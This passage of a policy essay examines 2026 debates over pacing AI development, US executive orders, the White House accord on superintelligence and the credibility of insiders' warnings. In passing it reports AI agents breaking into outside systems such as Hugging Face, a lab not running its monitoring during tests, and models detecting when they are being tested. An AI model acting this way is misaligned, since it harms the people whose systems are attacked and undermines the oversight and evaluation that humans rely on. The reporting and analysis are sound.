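Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, calls *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. The paper's most obvious limitation is that it leaves out future people. In the online discussion of the paper, a defender replied that governments usually take an even narrower view, since they give little weight to living people in other countries. That is a fair description of politics, but it doesn't show that future people should count for nothing. Bostrom says that his analysis does not on its own support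 any particular policy.

### Whether the frontier or adoption limits the benefits

Many of today's benefits depend on people using existing models, and a firm may have to reorganize its work before it gains much from them. Jones cites the economists Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, who noted in 2021 that AI could even slow growth at first while firms make these changes, a pattern similar to the adoption of electricity.

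If firms gain little from AI mainly because they have yet to reorganize around it, they could gain a lot from existing models while frontier development slowed. But a firm may also gain little because the models are not reliable enough. In that case, better models would help, and slowing development would delay their arrival.

The cost of pacing also depends on whether adoption can begin before the better model arrives. Suppose that a hospital needs five years to modernize its records and that the model it wants will be ready in two. If the model takes three years instead, the hospital loses nothing. A new drug is different, since trials can't begin until someone has discovered it. If AI would find the drug in two years and trials take eight, patients get it in ten. A one-year delay in the AI means that they wait 11 years, even though trials take up most of the time. (These numbers are illustrative.)

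Slow adoption therefore reduces the benefits lost by slowing AI development for much office software, but not necessarily for medicine, where the benefits are strongest. Bostrom expects clinical trials to prevent a rapid fall in death rates even when AI is close to superintelligence, so most of the deaths caused by a year's delay now would occur many years later. The total would be no smaller unless faster trials or other medical progress made up the lost time.

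Most pacing proposals would also delay progress by much less than a year. In the earlier example, a 90-day wait sets a company back by 48 days a year. If AI would prevent 10% of deaths, that delay would lead to about 800,000 additional deaths for each year the rule applied. The rule would have to reduce the chance of extinction by 0.01 percentage points to offset them. But a shorter delay also leaves less time for safety work, so it may reduce the risk by less.

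### Time for workers to adapt

Slower change could help workers if it gave them time to find other jobs or learn new skills. Amodei lists serious economic disruption among AI's risks. Young people could suffer first, since the easiest way for an employer to cut jobs is to stop hiring.

Suppose that an occupation will lose 30% of its jobs and that 5% of its workers retire or leave each year. If the change takes six years, employers can simply stop hiring and dismiss nobody. If it takes three, they also have to dismiss 15% of the original workers. The slower change protects people who already have jobs, but in both cases employers hire no one new. Young people benefit from the extra time mainly if they learn early enough to train for something else. (These numbers are illustrative too.)

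Slowing frontier development would do little to protect jobs that today's models can already do, because employers can keep adopting those models. Protecting those jobs would require slowing deployment, which most insiders do not ask for and which would deny people benefits they could have now. Slower development would do more to protect jobs that today's models cannot yet do, but the extra time would do little for workers unless schools, employers or governments used it to prepare them.

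## How governments have turned the case for speed into policy

The Trump administration has acted on its case for speed mainly by removing rules and discouraging new ones. Between January 2025 and October 2026, it ended the main federal reporting duty for AI developers, tried to stop states from creating their own, and asked companies to take voluntary safety measures instead. Neither these actions nor the rules Trump removed set a limit on how fast a company may develop AI.

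### What Trump repealed

Trump revoked President Joe Biden's order on AI on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026). The White House's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023) had singled out "dual-use foundation models", large general-purpose models that could help non-experts make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, carry out powerful cyberattacks, or evade human control through deception. It required developers of the most powerful ones to tell the government about their training runs and share the results of safety tests. A company that filed its reports could still train its next model as fast as it liked, so the revocation deprived the government of information but removed very little that had slowed developers down.

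Three days later Trump signed a replacement order (Federal Register, 2025) that made "global AI dominance" national policy and gave officials 180 days to write a plan.

The US federal government's *2025 AI Action Plan*, published in July 2025, directs the White House budget office to work with agencies on repealing rules that hinder AI. It also directs agencies that fund AI to give less to states whose AI rules might make the money less effective. Officials must review investigations that the Federal Trade Commission began under Biden to check whether they unduly burden AI innovation. The plan requires nothing of AI companies.

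Some of the plan is close to what the insiders say. It states that "the inner workings of frontier AI systems are poorly understood" and calls for a military research program on interpreting and controlling models, as well as federal support for better tests. It also argues that AI's benefits are often held back by slow adoption, especially in large organizations, rather than by a shortage of models. This weakens the case for developing frontier models faster.

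### The campaign against state laws

With the federal duty gone, binding rules were most likely to come from the states. Trump signed an order against state AI laws on 11 December 2025. The White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) justifies the order by citing "a race with adversaries for supremacy". The order directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, and it put some federal broadband money at risk for states whose laws the administration considered onerous. But only Congress or a court can override a state law, so the order could only make such laws more expensive to pass and defend.

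In a March 2026 legislative framework, the White House (2026) asked Congress to preempt state AI laws that impose "undue burdens", meaning that federal law would override them. States could still enforce their general laws against fraud and harm to children, decide where data centers go, and set rules for their own use of AI. They could not regulate AI development or penalize a developer because someone else used its model to break the law.

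A good argument for a single national standard is that people in all fifty states use the same model, and fifty sets of conflicting duties could burden its developer without making anyone safer. But under the framework, Congress would also create no new federal body to regulate AI, and would rely on existing regulators and industry standards. A health regulator can judge a diagnostic tool, but no existing regulator supervises how a company trains a general-purpose model. If Congress adopted the framework unchanged, the states would lose their authority over training, the stage that worries insiders most, and no federal regulator would take it over.

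The framework, a nonbinding proposal, would have Congress ensure that national security agencies understand frontier models and have plans for their dangers. This would give the government more knowledge but no power to stop anything.

### Government tests before release

The administration became more cautious in June 2026, apparently because frontier models had become so good at hacking. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an order that Trump signed on 2 June, gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary procedure:

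1. The Treasury and two security agencies develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities.
2. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
3. The developer of such a model may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, partly to strengthen the defenses of critical infrastructure.

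This fits Bessent's argument that American models can serve as a shield. Much of the order is mandatory for federal agencies, which had 30 days to prioritize cyber defense and set up a clearinghouse to coordinate finding and fixing software flaws.

The order expressly rules out requiring developers to obtain a license or approval before release. *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else*, from the German technology outlet heise, calls developers "voluntold", meaning that someone else has volunteered them. A company that sells to the government may find the invitation hard to refuse.

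Trump's order brought back a kind of review that he had abolished 17 months earlier, but PPC Land goes too far in describing it as a full circle. The new procedure tests only for hacking and needs the company's consent, whereas Biden's reporting duty was mandatory and his order also covered weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. Thirty days is the maximum, so a company could offer as few as two.

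The larger gap is that the government's access depends on a planned release. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face the following month ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. OpenAI could have followed the June procedure in full without giving the government access to that model.

### The White House accord

On 29 September, after a summer of such incidents and Amodei's call for pacing, Trump hosted nearly two dozen technology leaders for lunch at the White House, according to Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*. Six of them signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with him: Amodei, Zuckerberg, Musk, Sundar Pichai of Google, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, and Greg Brockman of OpenAI. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* and Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety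 Accord*, list Brockman as OpenAI's signer, though some accounts name Altman, who was giving the main speech at an OpenAI event in Silicon Valley that day. The heads of Microsoft and the chipmaker AMD attended but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

The accord fills one page, plus a page of signatures. It says that companies training and deploying frontier models should have four layers of controls and audits:

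- internal controls that monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and that keep models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and gets problems fixed;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that makes its own assessment of the controls;
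- an independent committee of the company's board that hears from the people running the controls and from both sets of auditors, and makes sure that someone fixes what they find.

Each layer is meant to catch what the previous one misses. In July, OpenAI was not running its monitoring system on the tests that went wrong. Under the accord, the internal team should notice such a gap, and the outside auditor could catch it if the team doesn't. The board committee matters when executives already know about a problem and do nothing. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a *New York Times* report, published on the day of the signing, that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before their models began hacking outside systems. A committee that hears directly from the safety team could overrule those executives.

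The accord is also broader than the June order because it covers training. The internal controls apply even to a research model that no customer will use.

But the accord, which Trump called "morally binding", creates no legal duty and has no penalties. Business Standard points out that it does not name a common auditor or a single testing method. Each company chooses its own auditor and method, and none of the four layers requires anyone to publish what the auditors find.

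A less obvious weakness is that the outside auditor assesses whether the controls "are operating as intended", and the company decides what they are intended to do. A company with weak controls that work as designed would pass. The embedded evaluators in Amodei's proposed law would also judge whether the safeguards are adequate.

### Whether companies can police themselves

The administration defends self-policing first by arguing that burdensome regulation would stifle innovation and help China, the same reason it gives for most of its AI policy. Its allies add that the companies have good reasons of their own to be careful. Huang said at the White House that "safety is how trust is earned", and Zuckerberg similarly argued that customers won't buy dangerous products.

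A stronger argument is that models change faster than laws. A test that Congress wrote into law in 2026 might be useless by 2028, while the companies have agreed to meet regularly and update their standards. Trump and the companies also signed the accord just 17 days after Amodei's September essay, much sooner than Congress could have passed a law. The accord doesn't rule out a law either, since its text says that "over time, it may make sense" to write these steps into laws or regulations.

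The best objection is that a promise does little to change what a company gains by breaking it. Suppose that a company gains 1 by quietly weakening its controls and loses r in reputation if outsiders find out, which happens with probability p. Reputation keeps it honest only if

p × r > 1

If outsiders notice one breach in five, the damage to the company's reputation has to be more than five times the gain from a breach to deter it. Public audits would make outsiders more likely to notice, but the accord sends the audits to the company's own board.

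The record of earlier promises is discouraging. Biden obtained voluntary safety commitments from several AI companies in 2023, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). Three years later, models from some of the same companies were breaking into outside systems. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause in February 2026 and faced no legal penalty. The accord may be slightly more enforceable than its critics allow, because the FTC has often treated a company's broken public promises as deception, but its promises are so general that such a case would be hard to win.

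Even companies that keep the accord run a legal risk, because the president's signature doesn't exempt them from the Sherman Act. Crowell & Moring warns that their regular meetings to set standards may raise antitrust concerns, and customers have already sued four of the six over an alleged agreement to slow down.

### The accord beside the insiders' requests

Insiders had made three sets of requests before the signing: the 2024 letter on whistleblowing, the employees' letter of July 2026, and Amodei's three steps of 12 September.

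| What insiders had asked for | What the accord provides |
|---|---|
| Outside evaluators with access close to an employee's (Amodei) | An outside auditor or evaluator, with no stated level of access |
| Evaluators who report incidents and assess training methods (Amodei) | Assessments of whether the company's controls work, for its board |
| A legal duty for all frontier companies to admit evaluators (Amodei) | A voluntary promise by six companies |
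| Common safety standards (Amodei) | Regular meetings to establish them |
| Limits on the rate of unchecked progress (Amodei) | Nothing |
| Tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research (employees, July 2026) | Nothing |
| Agreements with China (Amodei) | Nothing |
| An anonymous channel to the board, regulators and an independent body (2024 letter) | A board committee that hears from safety teams and auditors |

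The companies promised weaker versions of most of the checks that insiders wanted, but nothing about the pace of development. Trump moved away from the request about China on the day of the signing. According to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*, he said he did not want to work with Xi on governing AI, although their governments had agreed a few days earlier to continue a dialogue on the subject.

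The signers and the administration drew different conclusions from the accord. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start". Sacks credited Trump's leadership for the companies' "accepting responsibility" for safety, and Basu describes him as treating the accord as mission accomplished. Two months later, Amodei proposed his five principles for a law.

### A new name and a task force

Trump also signed an order that day requiring federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" or "AI" in their letters, websites and reports. He disliked the old term because, he said, the technology is "not artificial". The order doesn't change earlier regulations or contracts, and the new term covers the same technologies as the existing legal definition of AI, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*. The order also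 gave Trump's science adviser 60 days to propose a definition to Congress, which could change what existing laws on AI cover.

Trump had told reporters he was considering a ten-member committee to oversee AI safety. On 4 October he announced the Super Intelligence Force, which has a broader and somewhat different job. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, the Pentagon's technology chief Emil Michael, and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. Carter (2026) also lists Vance and Bessent as members in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*. The Force will consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organizations, infrastructure operators and AI companies, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

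The Force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and to recommend what the federal government should do. Counting from the announcement, the report is due on 1 February 2027. According to Cybernews, citing a *Wall Street Journal* report, the Force's charter also requires it to review how companies and agencies report AI-related breaches and hacks, and to suggest a stronger federal response "under existing authorities". That wording suggests that the Force will not ask Congress for new powers, at least on incidents. A better reporting system would also help with the new US-China incident channel.

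The Force has to judge the risks of AI while keeping the United States in the lead, and those jobs can conflict. Clayton already seems to have a view. He told the *Journal* that "the risk of not being first is high". But his group includes the head of an agency that can investigate AI companies, and an intelligence chief should be able to learn about incidents the public never hears about. Little is publicly known about the Force's work since October.

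### Europe, Britain and the American states

The European Union has gone further than Washington in making safety duties compulsory. Under its AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must test them, assess and reduce serious risks, secure the models against theft, and report serious incidents. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce those duties with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual revenue, and it can order a model off the European market.

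The EU has also made a concession to speed by postponing the AI Act's duties for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, until December 2027 for some and August 2028 for others. The delay affects rules on particular uses of AI, but the EU has started to enforce the act's rules on the models themselves. This is nearly what an insider who favors pacing would choose, although the act sets no limit on pace and can't stop an American company from training a model or using it internally in the United States.

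Britain has no frontier AI bill. Its AI Security Institute publishes findings that reflect badly on both the developers and itself, but it depends on the developers' cooperation and cannot block a release.

Some American states have passed binding laws despite Trump's campaign against them. California's Senate Bill 53 has required large developers to publish safety protocols and report critical incidents since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from January 2027. Crowell & Moring reports that Illinois requires safety audits and that California has passed laws creating a process to validate AI auditors. This validation process would fill one of the accord's gaps, because an auditor's approval is more credible if someone other than the client has vetted the auditor.

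A binding law can still be a weak deterrent. California can fine a developer up to $1 million for a violation, while OpenAI is reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from investors. The largest European fine for a company with $50 billion in annual revenue would be $1.5 billion. State law may have more effect through disclosure than through fines, since reports to state officials can also reach Congress, investors and the press.

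### Talk of speed and official acts

The administration has done what it said it would on the pace of development. It has never required a company to delay training, and its framework would stop the states from doing so. But its actions on the dangers of AI have not matched its rhetoric. On 13 September, Trump said that people who wanted guardrails were worrying about things that wouldn't happen. Sixteen days later he signed a document about models that hack into systems and about biological and chemical threats. In his June order, he had already asked the country's intelligence and security agencies to measure how dangerous new models are.

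Those two positions are compatible if the administration thinks the risks are real but companies can manage them without slowing down. The June order and the accord make sense on that view, which is easier to defend than the claim that nothing will go wrong. That view depends on the voluntary checks working, and the government has given itself few ways to find out whether they do. It can test a model's hacking skills if the developer agrees, but the accord gives it no right to see an auditor's report.

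Revoking Biden's order probably did little to speed up frontier AI development, because the order had hardly slowed it. The accord will probably do little to slow it either, unless a company's own auditors persuade its board to wait. The delays that OpenAI and Anthropic announced in 2026 were their own decisions, not required by any federal rule.

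## Whether the insiders' warnings can be trusted

Many people who warn about AI own shares in the companies that build it or earn salaries from them. Their critics make five accusations.

One argument against trusting the warnings is that they advertise the product, since a model that could threaten humanity must be very powerful. The New Republic's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Wants Us to Think He's Building a God* made this case from the left in June 2026. Its writer, who covers climate change, finds Amodei's warnings "eerily familiar" because oil companies also began to echo scientists once governments seemed ready to act, then dropped most of their climate plans. On the right, Trump's adviser David Sacks said in May 2025 that loss of control and mass unemployment were legitimate worries, but that Anthropic hyped them far beyond the evidence, according to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw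 Through Anthropic* (2026).

Sacks also accuses Anthropic of regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes its regulation to benefit itself. By August 2026 he was calling the regulator Anthropic preferred a "DMV for AI", after the state offices where Americans line up for driving licenses. He predicted that models would wait in a queue for their tests while China won. In *Claude's cultish creators see AI doom — and a big opening in DC*, Wilcox (2026) sees a threat to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without paying Anthropic.

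A third accusation concerns the timing of Amodei's September essay, which came before Anthropic's stock listing in November. Alberto notes that some readers took the essay as "a marketing ploy ahead of the IPO", though he thinks Amodei is mostly honest.

Trump sees a political plot. On 14 September he wrote of a "sick conspiracy against AI and Data Centers" that pleased only China, and he accused Amodei of pretending to be a "perfect little angel" (Edelson, 2026, *Battle over AI escalates and Trump attacks those demanding restrictions*).

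TVW describes some skeptics who argue that talk of doomsday distracts people from the harm AI does now. LeCun has a related fear of centralized control, because he expects people to get nearly all their information through AI.

### How much an interested warning is worth

A warning is evidence of danger to the extent that people are likelier to give it when the danger is real than when it is not. Let p be the probability of danger before the warning, and let L be the chance of hearing the warning if the danger is real, divided by the chance of hearing it if the danger is not. Bayes' rule then gives

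probability after the warning = pL / (pL + 1 − p)

With p at 10%, the results are:

| L | Probability after the warning |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 2 | 18% |
| 8 | 47% |

All the numbers in this example are illustrative. A company that would issue the same warning whether or not the danger was real has an L of 1, so its warning leaves the probability at 10%. Proof that Amodei only wanted to sell Claude would remove a reason to believe him, but it would not be evidence that AI is safe.

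Sincerity helps only up to a point. Suppose that 80% of insiders would believe in the danger if it were real, and 40% would believe in it even if it weren't, because people who already fear AI often choose to work on its safety. If they all spoke honestly, L would be 0.8/0.4 = 2. Now suppose that half of the insiders who don't believe in the danger would warn of it anyway, to sell products or influence laws. Then

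L = (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5) / (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5) = 0.9/0.7 = 1.29

and a warning raises the probability from 10% to only 12.5%. Proof that a particular insider is honest would raise it to 18%. To go higher, a listener would need some reason to think that insiders judge the danger well.

Several warnings are stronger evidence than one only if they are partly independent. Ten fully independent warnings, each with a likelihood ratio (L) of 2, would raise a 10% probability to 99%. That is far too large an increase when the warnings come from ten colleagues who read the same essays and talk to each other regularly.

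### Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old pretraining researcher, announced on 8 September 2026 that he was leaving Anthropic and the AI industry. He wrote that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI, his previous employer, was acting responsibly, and that they were "gambling with our lives". Coxon thinks the companies' safety work is inadequate for the pressure they are under, though he did not call it fake, as Stanciuc (2026) points out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. He also thinks private companies should not make such a decision alone.

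Coxon told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had worked at Anthropic for four months and that employees had to stay for six before their shares vested. By leaving early, he gave up his shares and any gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". That is good evidence of sincerity, because someone who wanted to profit from a false alarm could have waited two months. The evidence is imperfect because he still holds shares in OpenAI and may have benefited in other ways from a post with more than 115 million views.

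Wilcox finds it suspicious that a communications firm was seeking interviews for Coxon the next day. The firm's involvement shows that somebody wanted the warning to spread, as Coxon presumably did. It doesn't show that the warning was false or that Anthropic arranged it. A publicity campaign for Anthropic probably wouldn't accuse the company of recklessness.

The resignation is weaker evidence about the danger itself. Coxon told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but he feared it would because "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners." His most specific observation was that models now regularly detect when they are being tested, which makes the tests less informative. A commentary in Fortune (2026) criticized his post as vague, with neither proof nor examples that regulators could act on. Another Fortune article (2026) noted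 that more senior people had said much the same at least four times since 2023. For people who had heard those earlier warnings, Coxon added evidence of conviction but few new facts.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that he agreed with Coxon and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. He also said that Anthropic did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and was not clearly on track to find one. This admission is hard to explain as advertising, because a company that wanted to look both powerful and responsible would prefer to say that its technology is dangerous in other people's hands. It therefore has a higher L than an ordinary warning. Hubinger's estimate is still one person's judgment, and a person who doubted the danger would be less likely to choose his job.

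The employees' letter of July 2026, which Fortune (2026) says more than 1,300 people signed, is mixed evidence that insiders' warnings can be trusted. Signing could annoy the employees' managers, and a slower pace could reduce the value of their shares. But Anthropic's Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist signed too, and both companies welcomed the letter, so their employees took little risk. A signature from someone at Google or Meta is probably more informative, because those companies have been less enthusiastic about slowing down. The signers also made a modest request, since they asked for the means to slow development later.

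It is reasonable to suspect hype when a company makes claims that flatter its product, especially if no outsider can check them, as with Anthropic's figures on how much of the company's code Claude writes. That suspicion is harder to justify for the attack on Hugging Face, because Hugging Face reported the intrusion to the police before it knew that OpenAI's models were responsible.

### The stock listing and the share price

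Anthropic had a lot of money at stake when Amodei published his September essay. The company had already submitted a confidential draft of its prospectus. On 19 November it sold shares at $83 each, which valued it at about $1.5 trillion. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic To Enter Nasdaq-100 Alongside December Reconstitution* (2026), the offering raised $81.3 billion, or $93.5 billion including the extra shares the underwriters bought.

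Yet the evidence that Anthropic timed its warnings for the listing is weak, and Outlook India found none. Amodei was already working on AI's risks in 2016, before Anthropic existed, and Sacks complained about his "pattern" of alarming announcements 18 months before the listing. The warnings may still be marketing, but they began too early for the November 2026 listing to have prompted them. The September essay also had more obvious causes, including the July attack and the public reaction to Coxon.

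The warnings also caused trouble for Anthropic. Its filing with the securities regulator stated that its models could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Common Dreams' *Ahead of Anthropic IPO, Warren Warns AI Giant* reported that Senator Elizabeth Warren quoted this in a late-October letter to Amodei and asked why the company was planning a record share sale at the same time. Warren took the danger seriously and objected that the sale would speed up development and leave ordinary savers exposed through their index funds.

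A warning in a prospectus deserves extra skepticism, because investors can sue a company that hides a serious risk, and lawyers therefore tend to include remote dangers along with likely ones. Anthropic could hardly have left out a danger that its chief executive discussed in public.

Then, on 30 November, Amodei announced the delay in training Anthropic's next model, and the shares rose 15.9% to $106.45. If investors rewarded the delay, it was not much of a sacrifice. But several other things happened that day:

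- The index provider MSCI added Anthropic to its global indexes at the close of trading. As Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic To Join MSCI Large Cap And FTSE Global Indexes* explains, funds that track an index have to buy the shares in it.
- An analyst estimated that Anthropic's annualized revenue would reach about $89 billion in December, up from $81 billion at the end of October. MarketBeat's *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Stock Jumps 15.9%* listed this and the index news as positive for the shares, and the training delay as negative.
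- Investors were expecting an Anthropic announcement about the security of encryption, according to *Anthropic Aktie Prognose* (2026).

The shares were also very volatile. They had fallen to $73.85 on 25 November and were already recovering before the announcement. They kept rising after it, and by 3 December were heading for a sixth daily gain in a row, cash.ch's *Anthropic plant KI-Labor* reported. The delay was not entirely news either, because Anthropic's October filing had mentioned one of more than a month. Some investors may have thought a careful company would fare better with regulators, but *Anthropic-Aktie* (2026) rightly says that outsiders cannot tell what caused the rise.

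The loss Amodei expected when he chose the delay is a better test of his sincerity than how the share price moved afterwards. Six weeks is a lot to lose in so close a race, so the delay is some evidence that he means what he says. But if the company needed the delay anyway, it gave up nothing by choosing it. Existing shareholders also have a reason to want good publicity now, because a ban on selling up to 303 million shares ends on 15 December. Those shares were worth about $32 billion at the 30 November price.

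### Rules that would bind every competitor

Amodei's call for a law covering every frontier company is weak evidence about his motives. An executive who feared a catastrophe but whose company would fall behind if it slowed down alone would ask for such a law, and so would one who wanted to burden his rivals. The details of the proposal are better evidence of which motive he has.

Some of Amodei's proposals fit the capture theory poorly. He would let the government block Anthropic's own models and would keep the company liable for harm even if it followed the new rules. His 60-to-90-day wait would first delay whichever company was ahead, giving the others time to catch up. Small companies would be exempt until they approached the frontier. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) also describes a "chilly reception outside Anthropic", although the other established companies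 should welcome the rules if the rules protected them all.

Other details better fit the view that the warnings are self-interested. Anthropic supports chip controls that would help it against its Chinese competitors. Rules that require strong safeguards would also help Anthropic, which sells closed models. Open-weight developers would find such rules harder to meet because people who download a model can remove its safeguards.

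Even if Amodei's motives are entirely good, the cost of complying would burden smaller companies more than Anthropic. Suppose the assessments, tests and evaluators cost $50 million a year for both Anthropic and a hypothetical newcomer with $500 million in revenue. That would be 10% of the newcomer's revenue, but about 0.06% of Anthropic's $81 billion in annualized revenue. Fees that rise with revenue would reduce Anthropic's advantage.

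The risk of regulatory capture is a good reason to examine the text of any law that Anthropic supports. Sacks's prediction of long queues is also a fair concern about the law's design, though it would be less serious if the testing agency had enough staff and a deadline for each test. But neither concern is evidence about whether frontier models are dangerous. Similarly, some untested drugs kill people whether or not drug companies profit from strict testing.

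### Political aims and neglected harms

Trump offered no evidence of a conspiracy in his posts. Wilcox cites specific connections, noting that Anthropic has hired former Biden officials and that several of its early investors came from effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good and has long worried about AI. One of those investors also helps fund a center that places journalists in newsrooms.

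These connections are a reason to treat warnings from people in the same circle as less than fully independent, but they don't show that the warnings serve one party. Steve Bannon and Susan Rice both signed the 2025 statement against superintelligence, and some of Anthropic's harshest critics, including Warren, are on the left. People with political aims can also be right, so even a conspiracy would be relevant to whether the danger is real only if it were feeding the public false information.

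The distraction charge is different because it can be true even if every warning is sincere and accurate. Journalists and legislators have limited time, and attention to extinction can leave less for fraud or biased hiring software. But the subjects don't always compete. The New Republic reports that Amodei's June proposals also covered job losses, domestic surveillance and the use of AI in war. The incidents of 2026 also make present and future harms harder to separate, since AI agents have already broken into real companies.

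LeCun's worry about central control applies more to some remedies than to the warnings. A licensing system that only three companies could satisfy would give them great influence over what people read and believe. Someone who fears both central control and the dangers the insiders warn about might prefer the parts of Amodei's plan that open companies to inspection over the parts that let officials decide which models may exist.

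### The interests behind the case for speed

The same test applies to people who say AI is safe enough to develop quickly. If p is again 10% and the speaker is twice as likely to give a reassurance when there is no danger as when there is, hearing it lowers p to about 5%. If the speaker would give the reassurance either way, p stays at 10%.

Chipmakers have an interest in speed because training larger models takes more chips, and they would lose sales if development slowed. Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron and TSMC also joined Microsoft and Google in buying $26 billion of Anthropic's stock when it listed, so they would lose money on their shares if Anthropic did badly. In Common Dreams' *Ahead of Anthropic IPO, Critics Warn of Potential Threat*, Evan LeFlore of the financial reform group Better Markets describes the money as "moving in a circle", since Anthropic spends much of it on its suppliers'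 products.

Politicians have interests too. Trump has called AI a "Golden Goose", and a president usually benefits from a rising stock market. Candidates also receive campaign money from the industry. Sacks, who says regulation would hurt startups, is a venture capitalist, and venture capitalists invest in startups.

Zuckerberg is an insider with access to unreleased models, so his view that the industry doesn't need a general slowdown deserves some weight. But his company would suffer from a slowdown that left Anthropic and OpenAI ahead, and Alberto already thinks others will struggle to catch those two. Zuckerberg's remark that Meta had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns is more informative than his reassurance, because it does little to help his case against a slowdown.

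Readers can spot weak arguments by looking for contradictions, even when they don't know the speakers' motives. In September, Trump wrote that the United States was leading China "by a lot", but Sacks has put the lead at only six to nine months. If Trump is right, the country has more room to slow down than Sacks thinks.

### What people with less at stake think

In a survey of AI researchers that AI Impacts published in September 2026, the median answer was about 10%. Aaron Scher described this figure to TVW as the chance that AI "kills us all". It is close to Hubinger's figure, although Hubinger's covers only the next decade.

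For its 2023 survey, AI Impacts invited people who had published at leading AI conferences, and about 15% responded. Most researchers in such a sample don't run AI companies and would gain little by frightening Congress. But they do have careers in AI, and those who worry about AI may be more willing to respond. The respondents' median estimate of the chance of human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" was 5% or 10%, depending on the version of the question. If the 2026 survey used similar wording, "kills us all" is too narrow a summary.

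The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, has consulted people further from the industry. Its 2022 tournament included AI experts and superforecasters, whom the organizers chose for their accuracy on earlier questions about world events. The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Months of debate hardly brought the two groups closer.

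This is the best evidence that insiders overestimate the danger, because superforecasters have little to gain from either answer. But both groups thought it very unlikely that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and it did. The superforecasters' good record of predicting elections and wars may not carry over to a technology that changes this quickly. Even if the risk is only 0.38%, removing about a fifth of it would justify a year's delay in the earlier example where AI would prevent 10% of deaths.

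In spring 2026 the institute asked a newer panel when AI would outperform even very good professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The panel combines superforecasters with computer scientists, economists, policy specialists and people from the industry, so some members do have a stake. Assuming it happens this century, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. The question was about timing, not danger, but anyone who accepts those dates has less reason to fear extinction within ten years. The institute says recent test results suggest that its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

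Independent testers can check the insiders' premises more directly than a survey can. Britain's AISI sells no AI models and would not profit from rules that shut out Anthropic's rivals. METR is less independent because it works inside Anthropic by invitation. Their evidence supports the insiders' claims that models sometimes misbehave seriously and that at least one company is speeding up. Neither claim yields a probability of extinction, so people who accept both can still give estimates as far apart as 0.38% and 10%.

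## Public opinion, elections and Congress

Surveys throughout 2026 found that most Americans think AI is developing too fast. They agree less about slowing it down, especially when pollsters mention the possible downsides. When a September poll asked voters which of 13 issues they cared about, AI came last.

### Whether AI is moving too fast

The AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research interviewed 2,140 American adults from 24 to 28 September. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% thought AI technology in the United States was developing too quickly, with a margin of sampling error of 2.9 percentage points. YouGov (2026) asked adults similar questions twice in the spring for *The Economist*. Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* covers an early 2026 poll that asked registered voters about the use of AI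 rather than its development. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) covers a September poll of 1,502 registered voters for a new organization launched by Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's RAISE Act as a state legislator.

| Poll | Date | Too fast | About right | Too slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News | Early 2026 | About 60% | About 30% | 6% |
| Economist/YouGov | 9–11 May | 71% | | 2% |
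| Economist/YouGov | 29 May–1 June | 65% | 22% | 1% |
| Bores's organization | September | About 50% | | |
| AP-NORC | 24–28 September | 64% | 27% | 8% |

The public was apparently uneasy before the attack on Hugging Face, Coxon's resignation and Amodei's call for pacing. YouGov's figure from around 1 June, before these events, is almost the same as AP-NORC's from September, after them.

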